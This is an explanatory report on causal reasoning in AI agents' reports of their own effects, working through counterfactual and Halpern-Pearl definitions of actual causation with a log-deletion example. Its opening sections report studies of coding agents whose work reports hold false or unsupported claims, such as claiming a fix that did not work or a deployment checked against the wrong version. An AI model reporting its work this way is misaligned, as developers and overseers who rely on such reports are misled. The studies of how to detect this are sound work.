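# How AI systems reason about and report the effects their actions actually produced

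## What it means for an action to have produced an effect

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It receives a task, chooses an action such as running a command, editing a file or issuing a refund, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. Its actions have effects outside the conversation, such as deleting files, changing database records, or making other programs fail or start working. At the end, the agent usually tells its user what it did and what effects its actions had. This message includes claims about cause and effect, and two bodies of research bear on whether they are true. Philosophers and computer scientists have spent decades developing tests for whether one event caused another. More recent research, most of it from 2025 and 2026, compares agents' messages with records of what the agents did.

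These messages need to be accurate because few people watch an agent work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who hand a programming task to an agent and later rely on its report to decide what to accept. Agents that resume the work later also rely on such records. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the 435 reports they annotated. People stop looking for a fault when an agent wrongly reports that its change fixed it, and someone may undo useful work and leave the real cause in place when an agent wrongly blames its change for a failure.

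### Predicted, intended and produced effects

The phrase "the effect of an action" can refer to three things. The predicted effect is what the agent expects to follow from the action. The intended effect is the part of the predicted effect that the agent acts to bring about. The produced effect is what the action actually causes.

In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, a user complained that database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create them, and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other components query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded any SQL (the language of database commands) that began with a comment, and every piece it received did. The agent had intended to create the tables and reported its prediction that they would exist as if it were a result, but its action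 had produced only an edited source file.

Agents foresee many effects they do not aim at, so intention needs a narrower definition than foresight. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If Bob were sure of the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect that he predicted but did not intend. In another example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over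 a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis produced the outcome he wanted, but he neither predicted nor intended that the accident would cause it.

Louis goes wrong because he believes the pedestrian and the uncle are two different people. Ward and colleagues distinguish an agent's subjective causal model from an objective one, and prove that when an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the subjective model. This result does not establish whether the decision is also a cause in the objective model, which alone determines the effect produced. An agent that writes its report from its subjective model without checking will describe what it expected to happen.

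### General and actual causation

*From Type to Token* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza, 2026) distinguishes "Smoking causes cancer", a claim about a regularity across a population, from "Alice's smoking caused her cancer", a claim about a single case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* lists several names for each kind of causation: "general", "type-level" or "population-level" for the regularity, and "singular", "token" or "actual" for the single case. This report uses "actual causation" to mean the relation between one particular event and one particular outcome, both of which occurred.

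An agent's report about its own effects is nearly always about actual causation, meaning whether one particular event caused another. Deleting log files may generally make audits fail, but last night's deletion did not cause last night's audit to fail if an expired password is what stopped the audit program. And a command that is harmless on almost every server can still bring down a particular one.

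Averages are poor evidence about a single run. Statisticians commonly estimate the average effect of a treatment over a group. Delbianco and colleagues contrast this with the individual causal effect, Y(1) − Y(0), which is the outcome for one individual with the treatment minus the outcome for the same individual without it. Nobody observes both outcomes, because each individual either gets the treatment or does not. When effects differ very widely between individuals, the average may describe none of them. General knowledge still helps. Delbianco and colleagues compare population data to scaffolding, because we may need it to learn about the single case, but it isn't part of the fact we learn.

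In one case from the study by Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that an installation command had generated a certain file. The record showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally writes that file. The automatic checker that Yang and colleagues built rejected it because nobody had directly observed the file.

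The definition of general causation is also more settled than that of actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of general causation, notes that every existing framework defines general causation precisely, whereas a universal definition of actual causation "has been elusive". Some theorists have given up looking for a single definition and accept several.

### One night, four variables

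A small example helps compare the candidate definitions. An agent deletes a log directory at 02:00. A job on the same machine, scheduled to delete that directory at 03:00 if it still exists, finds nothing to delete. At 04:00 an audit program that needs the logs starts, and it crashes because they are missing.

The standard way to write such a story down is a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that fixes its value from other variables and background conditions. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives the form that most of the later literature uses. Here every variable is 1 if what it represents happens and 0 if it does not.

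| Variable | Equals 1 if | Equation | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | the agent deletes the directory at 02:00 | background conditions fix it | 1 |
| J | the job deletes the directory at 03:00 | J = not D | 0 |
| M | the logs are missing at 04:00 | M = D or J | 1 |
| C | the audit crashes | C = M | 1 |

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The equation for M computes M from D and J, and it cannot be rearranged to compute D from M. The background conditions cover everything the model takes for granted: that the job is switched on, that nobody restores the directory, that the audit has no other reason to fail, and whatever led the agent to its decision. A context assigns a value to every one of these conditions. Because the equations contain no loops, each context gives every variable exactly one value.

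The equations hold on every night with this set-up, including nights when the agent does nothing. Only the column of actual values is specific to the night of the crash. Halpern and Hitchcock make the same point with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would start. The equation alone does not show which of the two started it, or whether there was a fire at all. Actual causation depends on what happened, so a test for it needs both the equations and the values.

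An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. Suppose an administrator copies the directory back just before 04:00. In the model, we replace M = D or J with M = 0. Then C = 0 and the audit runs. D stays at 1 and J at 0, because changing an effect does not change its causes, just as pushing up a barometer's needle does not raise the air pressure.

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. To evaluate one, we keep the context of that night fixed, make the intervention, and solve the equations again. Had the agent not deleted the directory, D would be 0. The job would then have found and removed the directory, so J = 1, M = 1 and C = 1, and the audit would still have crashed. Whether the agent's deletion caused the crash depends on the test of causation we apply. Under the simplest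 test it did not, but that test is widely thought to fail in cases like this one.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a story of the same form. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. The agent's deletion corresponds to Suzy's hit, and the job's to Billy's. They use the story to show how much depends on the choice of variables. If we replaced J with a variable S for "the job is switched on" and wrote M = D or S, the model would always give the correct value for M. But D and S would play identical roles, so the model could not distinguish the night when the agent got there first from a night when both deletions happened at the same moment. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that there need not be a uniquely right set of variables, but that once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations*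 (2005) that a causal claim is therefore true or false only relative to a particular model and context. They regard this as a strength of the approach, since people do argue about which model to use, both in court and in ordinary life.

An agent can be wrong about the equations or about the context. If it has never heard of the scheduled job, its subjective model contains only M = D and C = M, and it will wrongly calculate that the audit would have run without its deletion. If the agent knows about the job but doesn't know that an operator had switched it off that evening, it will wrongly calculate that the crash would have happened anyway.

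### The run as a trajectory

An agent's knowledge of its effects begins with the trajectory, the record of its run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, represents the trajectory as a sequence of actions and observations, (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T). A checking program then compares the final state of the environment with the state the task called for. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) adds s_k, the state from which the agent decides at each step, which consists of the instructions, the tool descriptions and all messages up to that point. The trajectory from the night of the crash contains the delete command as an action, followed by the tool's reply as an observation.

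The final state is easy to confuse with the agent's last message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, illustrates the difference with a flight booking. The agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) divides the written traces of a run into three: the plan the agent states, the log of its tool calls, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software writes the log as the calls happen, so the log can be used to check the other two. However, the log doesn't automatically capture everything that follows from the agent's actions. The job found nothing to delete and the audit crashed, but both events happened in other programs after the deletion. They enter the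 trajectory only if the agent later reads the scheduler's log and the audit's error message. Suppose it reads both at 04:10 and then writes to its user.

Shah treats a whole run as a structural causal model. Each action is a variable, and the language model is the mechanism that sets its value, with some randomness, from the state before it. Replacing one action is then an intervention. Canale and Soulis carry out such interventions by restoring a simulated back office to the moment before a chosen step, substituting a different action, and letting the same agent continue. This makes setting D to 0 an experiment, but it requires restoring the environment, which nobody can do on a live server.

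### Three kinds of claim in a report

The agent's message at 04:10 might contain these sentences:

- "I deleted the log directory at 02:00."
- "The logs are missing."
- "My deletion crashed the audit."

"I deleted the log directory at 02:00" is an act claim because it asserts that the agent took a certain action. In the model, it amounts to D = 1. The evidence is the tool log entry and a reply showing that the command ran without error on the right directory. Act claims can also be negative. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give the example "I did not modify the config", which they count as supported when no log entry touches that file. The log can also refute an act claim. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection said it had added a tooltip in seven places, including a chart button, but it had added only supporting code at the button, and no tooltip appeared.

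"The logs are missing" is a claim about state (M = 1), and it would be equally true if the job had removed them. A directory listing taken at 04:00 is enough to verify it. The observation must be of the right object at the right time, and agents make mistakes here. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported the production system "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for an older version of the software, and the version with the fix had not yet started.

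"My deletion crashed the audit" is a causal claim. It requires that D = 1, that C = 1, and that the deletion caused the crash, which no single log entry can establish. Anthropic suggests testing a customer-service agent both on whether it called the refund tool and on whether the refund now counts as processed. An agent can pass both checks even though its call changed nothing, if a human colleague issued the refund a minute earlier. For the audit, the relevant evidence includes an error message that names the missing directory, which ties C to M and helps to exclude other reasons for the crash; the job's configuration, which gives the equation for J; and the scheduler's log, which shows that the job found nothing to delete.

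Agents assert causes on much less evidence than this. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an application played no sound, and the agent named one component of the audio system as the cause, although none of its observations had isolated that component. It then wrote a replacement that compiled, but this didn't establish why there was no sound.

Everyday verbs make causal claims hard to spot because they combine claims about an act, a state and a cause. "I fixed the login error" asserts that the agent changed something, that the error no longer occurs, and that the change is the reason. A reader who confirms the edit and sees the login working has checked the act and the state, but not whether the edit fixed the error. Even with complete evidence about the audit, two engineers who accept every equation and every value in the table may disagree about whether the agent's deletion crashed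 it, because they apply different tests of what counts as a cause.

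## Counterfactual tests of whether an action was a cause

### The but-for test

The but-for test counts an action as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the action. The idea dates back at least to David Hume, who in 1748 defined a cause as something without which its effect would never have existed. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the test as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases (lawsuits over injury and damage).

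Under this test, the agent's deletion did not cause the crash, since with D = 0 the job deletes the directory and the audit still crashes. This is hard to accept, because the agent's command was the only thing that removed any logs that night. Nothing earlier in the model counts as a cause of the missing logs either, because changing D alone or J alone leaves M at 1. Yet the missing logs do count as a cause of the crash, since the audit would have run if somebody had put them back just before 04:00.

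Philosophers use the term preemption for cases where one cause produces an outcome and thereby stops a backup that would have produced it. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl describe two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns the house down before fire B arrives, and they note that many juries would consider fire A the actual cause even though fire B would certainly have destroyed the house. Similarly, an agent that writes "The audit would have failed anyway" may be telling the truth, but it has not said whether its deletion crashed the audit.

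The test is much more reliable when it gives a positive answer. If an operator had switched the job off that evening, setting D to 0 would give C = 0, and the deletion would count as a cause of the crash on every account in this section. The accounts differ on cases in which something else would have produced the same outcome.

### Lewis's chains of dependence

The best-known attempt to deal with such cases is David Lewis's *Causation* (1973). Lewis ranked possible worlds, the ways the world might have gone, by their overall similarity to the actual one. On his account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when some world with both A and B is more similar to ours than any world with A but without B. An event e depends on an event c when both occurred and e would not have occurred without c.

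So far this is the but-for test, but Lewis holds that dependence is sufficient for causation, not necessary. On his account, if d depends on c and e depends on d, then c caused e, even if e would still have occurred without c.

To find such a chain, we have to know what the closest world without the middle event is like. Lewis holds that this world normally matches the actual one until just before the event, when a small violation of the laws of nature prevents it. The event's own causes therefore stay in place. Suppose the agent had run a script that cancelled the 03:00 job and then deleted the directory. The crash does not depend on the script, because without it the job would have deleted the logs. But the script did cause the logs to be missing at 02:30, and if they had still been there then, the job would have remained cancelled and the audit would have run. Both links hold, so the script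 caused the crash.

In the original example, only the absence of the directory stops the job, so the chain of dependence breaks. The logs would still have been there at 02:30 without the agent's deletion, but the job would then have deleted them at 03:00 and the audit would have crashed anyway. If we use 03:30 as the middle event instead, the crash does depend on the logs being missing then, but their absence no longer depends on the agent. Using both times in one chain also fails, because logs present at 02:30 would still have been gone by 03:30.

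Describing the events more finely doesn't help either. Lewis remarks that Socrates's actual death is a different event from the other deaths he might have died. We could similarly distinguish the absence that began at 02:00 from the one that would have begun at 03:00. But the audit would have crashed on either one, so the crash does not depend on the absence that began at 02:00.

Halpern and Pearl use their two fires to make the same objection to Lewis, that an effect may fail to depend on its cause even indirectly. They also deny that whenever A causes B and B causes C, A causes C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis later revised his theory fairly radically because of doubts about its treatment of preemption. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), he called it obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails.

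### Holding fixed what actually happened

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but let us apply it with parts of the actual situation held in place. Their definition has gone through three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. The most recent comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Relative to a model and a context, the event X = x caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

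- **AC1:** X = x and the outcome both actually happened.
- **AC2:** There is some set of other variables, W, and some alternative value x′, such that if we set X to x′ and hold every variable in W at its actual value, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC3:** X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 is needed because X can stand for several variables at once. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so anything that passes the but-for test also counts as a cause under this definition.

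On the night of the crash, D = 1 and C = 1, so AC1 holds. AC3 holds because D is a single variable, so there is nothing to remove. For AC2, we put J into W and hold it at 0.

| Variable | The actual night | D set to 0 | D set to 0, J held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (agent deletes) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| J (job deletes) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M (logs missing) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (audit crashes) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The crash does not happen in the last column, so the agent's deletion caused the crash. This column describes the witness world, the alternative world that shows that the outcome depends on the action. This world is strange because the directory is still there at 03:00, yet a working job leaves it alone. Halpern justifies holding J fixed by pointing to how people argue about the thrown rocks. They defend the claim that Suzy broke the bottle by saying that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Similarly,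 someone who blames the agent will say that the job deleted nothing that night.

The definition also shouldn't count the job as a cause. To check this, we add the variable S ("the job is switched on") and rewrite the equation for J as J = S and not D. On the actual night S = 1. If we set S to 0, J stays at 0, M stays at 1 and the audit still crashes. Holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that, so the job was not a cause of the crash, even though it was ready to delete the logs.

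Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from cases of preemption that arguing for one candidate cause over another requires a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause. If two people shoot at a victim, the side on which the bullet entered can show whose shot was fatal. In the audit, the scheduler's log entry is such a variable, because it would have recorded a deletion if the 03:00 job had removed the directory. A listing that shows the logs missing at 04:00 is consistent with either candidate being the cause.

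### What the earlier versions got wrong

The 2001 and 2005 versions allowed us to give the variables in W values they did not actually have. To show that the deletion caused the crash, we could imagine the job switched off (S = 0) and then apply the but-for test. But the same freedom can wrongly make the job look like a cause, because the crash depends on the job if we imagine that the agent deleted nothing.

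Halpern and Pearl ruled this out by adding a condition. The outcome must still happen when the candidate cause has its actual value and W has its imagined values, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The job fails this condition because if we imagine D = 0, keep S at 1 and return J to its actual value of 0, the directory survives and the audit runs.

A 2003 counterexample from Hopkins and Pearl forced the first revision. In it, Ann loads Bob's gun, but Bob does not shoot. Carl loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Nobody would say that Ann's loading caused the death. But the 2001 version counted it as a cause, because in an imagined situation where Bob shoots and Carl does not, the prisoner dies only if Ann has loaded the gun. The 2005 version also requires the outcome to happen when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we stop Carl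 from shooting and leave Bob as he was, the prisoner lives, so Ann's loading no longer counts as a cause.

Several other counterexamples motivated the 2015 version. In one, from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and it lights when at least two switches are in the same position. Switch A is at 1, while B and C are both at −1, so the lamp lights and A seems irrelevant. Under the 2005 version, A is a cause because we may imagine B at 1, and then the lamp lights only if A is at 1 or −1, matching B or C. Under the 2015 version, A is not a cause, because B and C can only be held at their actual positions, which match wherever A is set.

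The restriction to actual values makes the extra condition unnecessary, and it makes the definition stricter and easier to compute. Halpern defends the definition by its usefulness and its handling of examples. He says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

### Two sufficient commands

Suppose there is no scheduled job, but two agents send delete commands that take effect at the same moment. Either command alone would have removed the directory, so M = D₁ or D₂. This is overdetermination, which differs from preemption because neither command stopped the other from working.

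Neither command passes the but-for test. Lewis set symmetrical cases like this aside because he had no firm opinions about them. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each command is a cause, because we may imagine that the other agent sent nothing. Under the 2015 definition, neither is a cause by itself, because holding D₂ at its actual value of 1 keeps the logs missing whatever the first agent does. The two commands together are a cause, because setting both to 0 saves the logs, and AC3 holds because changing only one would not save them. Each command is then "part of a cause", and Halpern suggests that these parts are often what people call causes in ordinary language.

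Suppose two agents each send a command to delete the same directory, and the server removes it only when both ask. Each command then passes the but-for test, because the directory would have remained without it. Halpern's 2015 definition makes each command a cause when both were needed, but only part of a cause when either was enough. The earlier definitions make each command a cause in both cases, and Halpern sees the newer distinction as an advantage. If the second command arrives late and returns an error because the directory is already gone, only the first command caused the loss, which is a case of preemption. The final state is the same in all these cases, so an agent has to check the tool replies and the server's rules to report its part correctly.

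Contributions of different sizes are harder to judge. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a cause. If 50 kilograms is enough, the two companies together are the cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the 2015 definition, because A's pollution kills the fish whatever B does. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause here, and he suggests handling the case with a measure of degree.

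Chockler and Halpern had already proposed such a measure in *Responsibility and Blame*, based on the 2001 definition. They count the smallest number of other variables, k, whose values we must change before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. The degree of responsibility is then 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the candidate is not a cause. If two agents each send a sufficient command, we must remove one command before the other becomes decisive, so each agent's degree is 1/2. With ten such agents, it is 1/10. In an election won 11–0, five voters must switch before a sixth can change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

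These numbers need not add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, the six voters' degrees add up to 6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the measure, warns that it does not behave like a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

In cases of preemption, the measure depends on which counterfactual situations we allow. The agent that deleted the directory before the job could do so has a degree of 1, because we held J at its actual value and changed nothing else. Chockler and Halpern obtain the same figure for Suzy by holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. But they point out that this contradicts the assumption that Billy never misses. If we rule out such a situation as unreasonable, we have to imagine that Billy does not throw, which is one change, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Likewise, if we rule out a working job that leaves the directory alone,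 we have to imagine the job switched off, and the agent's degree falls to 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what the agent believed before it acted. The degree of blame is the agent's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations it thought possible, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Suppose the agent gave a probability of 10% to a situation like the actual one and 90% to situations in which no program needs the logs. Its degree of responsibility for the crash is 1, but its degree of blame is 0.1. They add that in court, the relevant beliefs may be those the agent should have had. An agent that could have read the audit's configuration would then be much more to blame.

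### How much depends on the variables

Changing the model's variables can reverse these results. If the model omits J, which records whether the job deleted anything, and sets M = D or S, the deletion is only part of a cause under the 2015 definition, like each of the two simultaneous commands. If the model includes J, the deletion is a cause by itself.

Adding a variable can also shift the blame. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match start together, and the same reasoning applies to the two simultaneous commands. Suppose we add a variable O for "only the second agent's command removed the directory", with the equation O = D₂ and not D₁, and change the equation for M to D₁ or O. On the actual night, O = 0. If we hold O at 0 and set D₁ to 0, the logs survive, so the first agent's command is a cause by itself, and the second agent's command is no longer even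 part of a cause. If the second agent wrote the model, it could clear itself without stating a false equation. Halpern considers this a feature, because including only this variable signals that we care only whether the first agent was involved.

The philosopher Ned Hall found some results of this kind plainly silly, and didn't think it helped to say that they hold only relative to a model. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, discusses Hall's example, restated here with two lamps, each with its own switch. If a model includes the right switch and whether the two switches agree, but leaves out the left switch, then the right switch counts as a cause of the left lamp being on. Halpern replies that this is a poor model of two lamps but a good model of a pollster who learns how Edward will vote, and learns about Betty only that she agrees with Edward.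 What the pollster heard about Edward is then one cause of what he records for Betty.

Halpern and Hitchcock accept that judgments of actual causation are partly subjective. After a road accident, a traffic engineer may blame the design of the road and a psychologist may blame the driver's recent breakup, and each answer can be reasonable. But they think a modeller should be able to defend a choice of variables, as a lawyer would have to, and they look for faults in what a model predicts about interventions. Several of their guidelines apply directly to the log example:

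- **Events at different times need different variables.** A single variable L for "the logs are missing", with no time attached, would give J = not L and L = D or J. If D = 0, these equations have no solution.
- **The values of one variable must exclude each other.** A variable that is 1 if the agent removed the logs and 0 if the job did leaves no room for a night when neither did. In such a model the crash can never depend on the agent.
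- **Logically connected events should not be separate variables.** "The agent deleted the directory" and "the agent deleted the directory quickly" cannot vary independently, since the agent cannot do the second without the first.

They also asked whether the answer stops changing as a model becomes more detailed. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept the model at which it stops; otherwise, an opposing lawyer could fairly object to any choice of model. Halpern showed that under the 2005 definition, an event can alternate between cause and non-cause infinitely often as we add variables, even if each addition preserves all the relations between the existing variables. Under suitable assumptions about which worlds are normal, its status can change only once, from cause to non-cause.

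### Same equations, different verdicts

Even with carefully chosen variables, a definition of causation that uses only the equations and the variables' values will misjudge some cases. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an assassin who decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put an antidote in the coffee anyway, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and this equation has the same form as the one for a fire that either lightning or a match would start. In both stories, all the corresponding variables equal 1. People readily call both the lightning and the match causes of the fire, so the definition must get one of the two cases wrong.

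Agents can easily be in the bodyguard's position. Suppose an agent installs a filter against a harmful kind of request, nobody sends one, and the service stays up. The claim "My filter kept the service running" has the same structure as the claim that one of two simultaneous delete commands caused the deletion. Under the 2005 definition both claims are true, and under the 2015 definition the filter and the command are each part of a cause.

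One response is to add variables until the equations differ. Halpern imagines a second version of Weslake's lamp, which lights when at least one of the three positions is unused. It lights in exactly the same circumstances as the original, but now switch A does seem to matter, because having it at 1 helps leave position 0 unused. Halpern adds variables such as "at least two switches are at −1" to describe the original mechanism and variables such as "no switch is at 0" to describe the new one. The definition then gives the expected answer for each version. He concedes that such variables may correspond to nothing physical, and requires only that we can make sense of intervening on them, for example by imagining a faulty connection.

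The other response is to rank worlds by how normal they are and exclude witness worlds that are too abnormal. One of Halpern's examples, which has the same equations as the log example, shows how hard it is to do without some such addition. This time the assassin poisons the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison. The antidote corresponds to D, the absence of poison to J and the survival to M, and all three have the same values as on the night of the crash. Under every version of the definition, the antidote caused the survival. Halpern agrees that this is counterintuitive, since the antidote only neutralised a threat that the bodyguard's own action had provoked. He would exclude the witness world, in which the assassin poisons the coffee even though there is no antidote,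 as too abnormal. But the witness world in the log example, in which a working job leaves the directory alone, is also abnormal, so anyone who excludes one of these worlds needs a reason to keep the other.

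## Preferential accounts: ordering the possible worlds

The word "preferential" has two senses here. Logicians call an account preferential if it ranks possible worlds, for example by how normal they are or how little they have changed, and answers a question using only the worlds that rank high enough. Economists speak of an agent's preferences among its available acts, which can reveal what the agent believes those acts would cause. We can use a ranking of worlds to decide whether the deletion at 02:00 counts as a cause of the crash, and the agent's preferences to find out whether it knew about the 03:00 job.

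### Normality and the idle job

Under Halpern's definition, the deletion counts as a cause of the crash because of a single witness world, in which the directory survives until 03:00 and a working job leaves it alone. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add an ordering of worlds by normality to the causal model and accept a witness only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. They attach this condition to the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, but it would fit any definition that relies on witness worlds. In the log example, the 2005 and 2015 versions use the same witness.

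"Normal" here covers what usually happens, what morality, law or company policy requires, and how a machine is supposed to work. Halpern and Hitchcock group these senses because people easily shift from one to another. Their rules for ordering worlds are rough. Variables normally follow their equations. One world is more normal than another if it is more typical in some respects and less typical in none. If each is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank one above the other.

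| | The actual night | The witness world |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | deletes the directory (D = 1) | leaves it alone (D = 0) |
| Job | finds nothing to delete (J = 0) | finds the directory and leaves it (J = 0) |
| Audit | crashes (C = 1) | runs (C = 0) |
| Abnormal, if the agent's task is to clear the directory nightly | nothing | the agent and the job |
| Abnormal, if the agent may not delete logs | the agent | the job |

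Suppose the agent's instructions are to clear the directory every night. Then nothing it did was abnormal, but in the witness world it skips its task and the job malfunctions. The witness is therefore less normal than the actual night, so it does not count. The model has no other witness, so the agent's deletion did not cause the crash.

Suppose instead that the operator had forbidden the agent to delete logs. The actual night now contains a forbidden deletion and the witness world contains a faulty job, so the rules leave the two incomparable. The deletion still doesn't count as a cause, because the witness has to be at least as normal as the actual night, and an incomparable world is not. To reach the opposite verdict, we also have to judge that a forbidden deletion is a bigger departure from normal than a scheduled job that fails to run. The witness is then more normal than the actual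 night, and the deletion counts as a cause of the crash.

This gives us a reason to treat the log example differently from the one with the same equations in which a bodyguard's antidote prompts an assassin to add poison. The deletion counts as a cause only because the agent broke a rule. Nobody had forbidden the antidote, so nothing about the actual events outweighs the strangeness of the witness world, and the antidote does not count as a cause of the survival.

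In Halpern and Hitchcock's account, whether a counterfactual is true depends only on the equations, not on the ordering, so "The audit would have failed anyway" is true whatever the agent was instructed to do.

Their condition also handles the case of an agent that installs a filter against harmful requests that nobody sends. In an equivalent case, someone puts an antidote in coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. The witness world has poison and no antidote. The poison makes it less typical than the actual world and the missing antidote makes it more typical, so the two worlds are incomparable and the antidote does not count as a cause of survival. Oddly, neither does the assassin's decision, because it has the same witness. Halpern and Hitchcock do not find this especially counterintuitive. They note that adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison would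 also work. For the filter, the variable would be whether it blocked a request, which an agent can check in the filter's log.

### Better and worse causes

The ordering can also rank causes. A candidate's best witness is its most normal one, and Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to call a candidate a cause more readily when its best witness is more normal. They apply this to an experiment by Knobe and Fraser. In the story, a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. Professor Smith and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to take down an important message. On a scale from −3 to 3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that Professor Smith caused the problem, and they tended to disagree that the assistant did. Both had to take a pen for the problem to arise. But a world in which the professor obeys the rule is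 more normal than one in which the assistant happens not to take a pen, so the ordering ranks the professor as the better cause.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, with average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. Since 4 is the midpoint, participants barely agreed that even the professor caused the problem. When the story was changed so that professors could take pens too, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different. People seem to judge possible causes against each other. If a server deletes a directory only when two agents both request it, and one of them lacked permission, readers of the incident report will probably name that agent as the cause and play down the other's role.

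In another example, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Halpern and Hitchcock treat Anne's negligence as less typical than carelessness by Bob but more typical than malice, which is the sort of special ranking the log example needed. Under this ranking, Anne's negligence is the better cause of the fire if Bob was careless, and Bob's malice is the better cause if he was malicious. Legally, Anne does not count as a cause at all if Bob acted from malice.

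Ranking by best witness may also explain why a cause seems weaker when a longer chain separates it from its effect. In the Irish case *Regina v. Faulkner*, a lit match aboard a ship ignited a cask of rum, the ship burned, Lloyd's lost a large sum, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The court held that the negligent lighting of the match was not a cause of his death, even though he would not have died without it. For the death to depend on the match, there had to be rum nearby, other flammable material near the rum, an insurance policy with Lloyd's and an executive in a fragile state of mind. For the death to depend on Lloyd's loss, only the fragile state of mind was needed. The match therefore has the less normal witness. On this view, a cause weakens more with the number of unusual conditions its effect relied on than with the number of links or hours in between.

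### Causes by default rules

In *Background default knowledge and causality ascriptions*, Bonnefon, Da Silva Neves and colleagues use default rules instead of equations. They model a person who knows only rules of the form "if A, then generally B", and ask when this person will call one event the cause of another. Such a rule is commonly read to mean that B holds in the most normal worlds where A holds, so a set of default rules implies an ordering of worlds by normality.

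Suppose that, in some context, the person learns that B was false, that A then happened, and that B became true. The judgment depends on what the person already believed about that context:

| Judgment | Belief about B in the context | Belief about B in the context after A |
|---|---|---|
| A caused B | generally false | generally true |
| A facilitated B | generally false | cannot say |
| A justified expecting B | cannot say | generally true |

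In their example, people who drive generally don't have an accident. If they drive drunk, one can no longer say that they generally avoid one, and if they drive both drunk and fast, they generally do have one. After such an accident, drinking and speeding together count as the cause, and drinking alone counts as having facilitated it.

Under these definitions, whether the deletion counts as the cause of the missing logs depends on what a person knows about the server. Someone who has never heard of the job thinks the logs are generally there at 04:00 and generally missing after a deletion, and will say that the deletion caused their absence. Someone who knows the job is switched on expects the logs to be gone by 04:00 anyway, so none of the three definitions applies. Someone who knows the job exists, but not whether it is switched on, has no expectation either way, so the deletion is only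 a reason to expect missing logs.

Bonnefon and colleagues prove that only something abnormal in the context can count as causing or facilitating a change. Suppose drivers were normally drunk and accidents were still rare. Accidents would then be rare among drunk drivers, so drink could not be what made an accident likely. A driver who believes that drunk driving is normal and accidents are rare will therefore never blame drink for an accident. An operator who regards an agent's unauthorised deletions as routine could likewise fail to blame them for the harm they cause.

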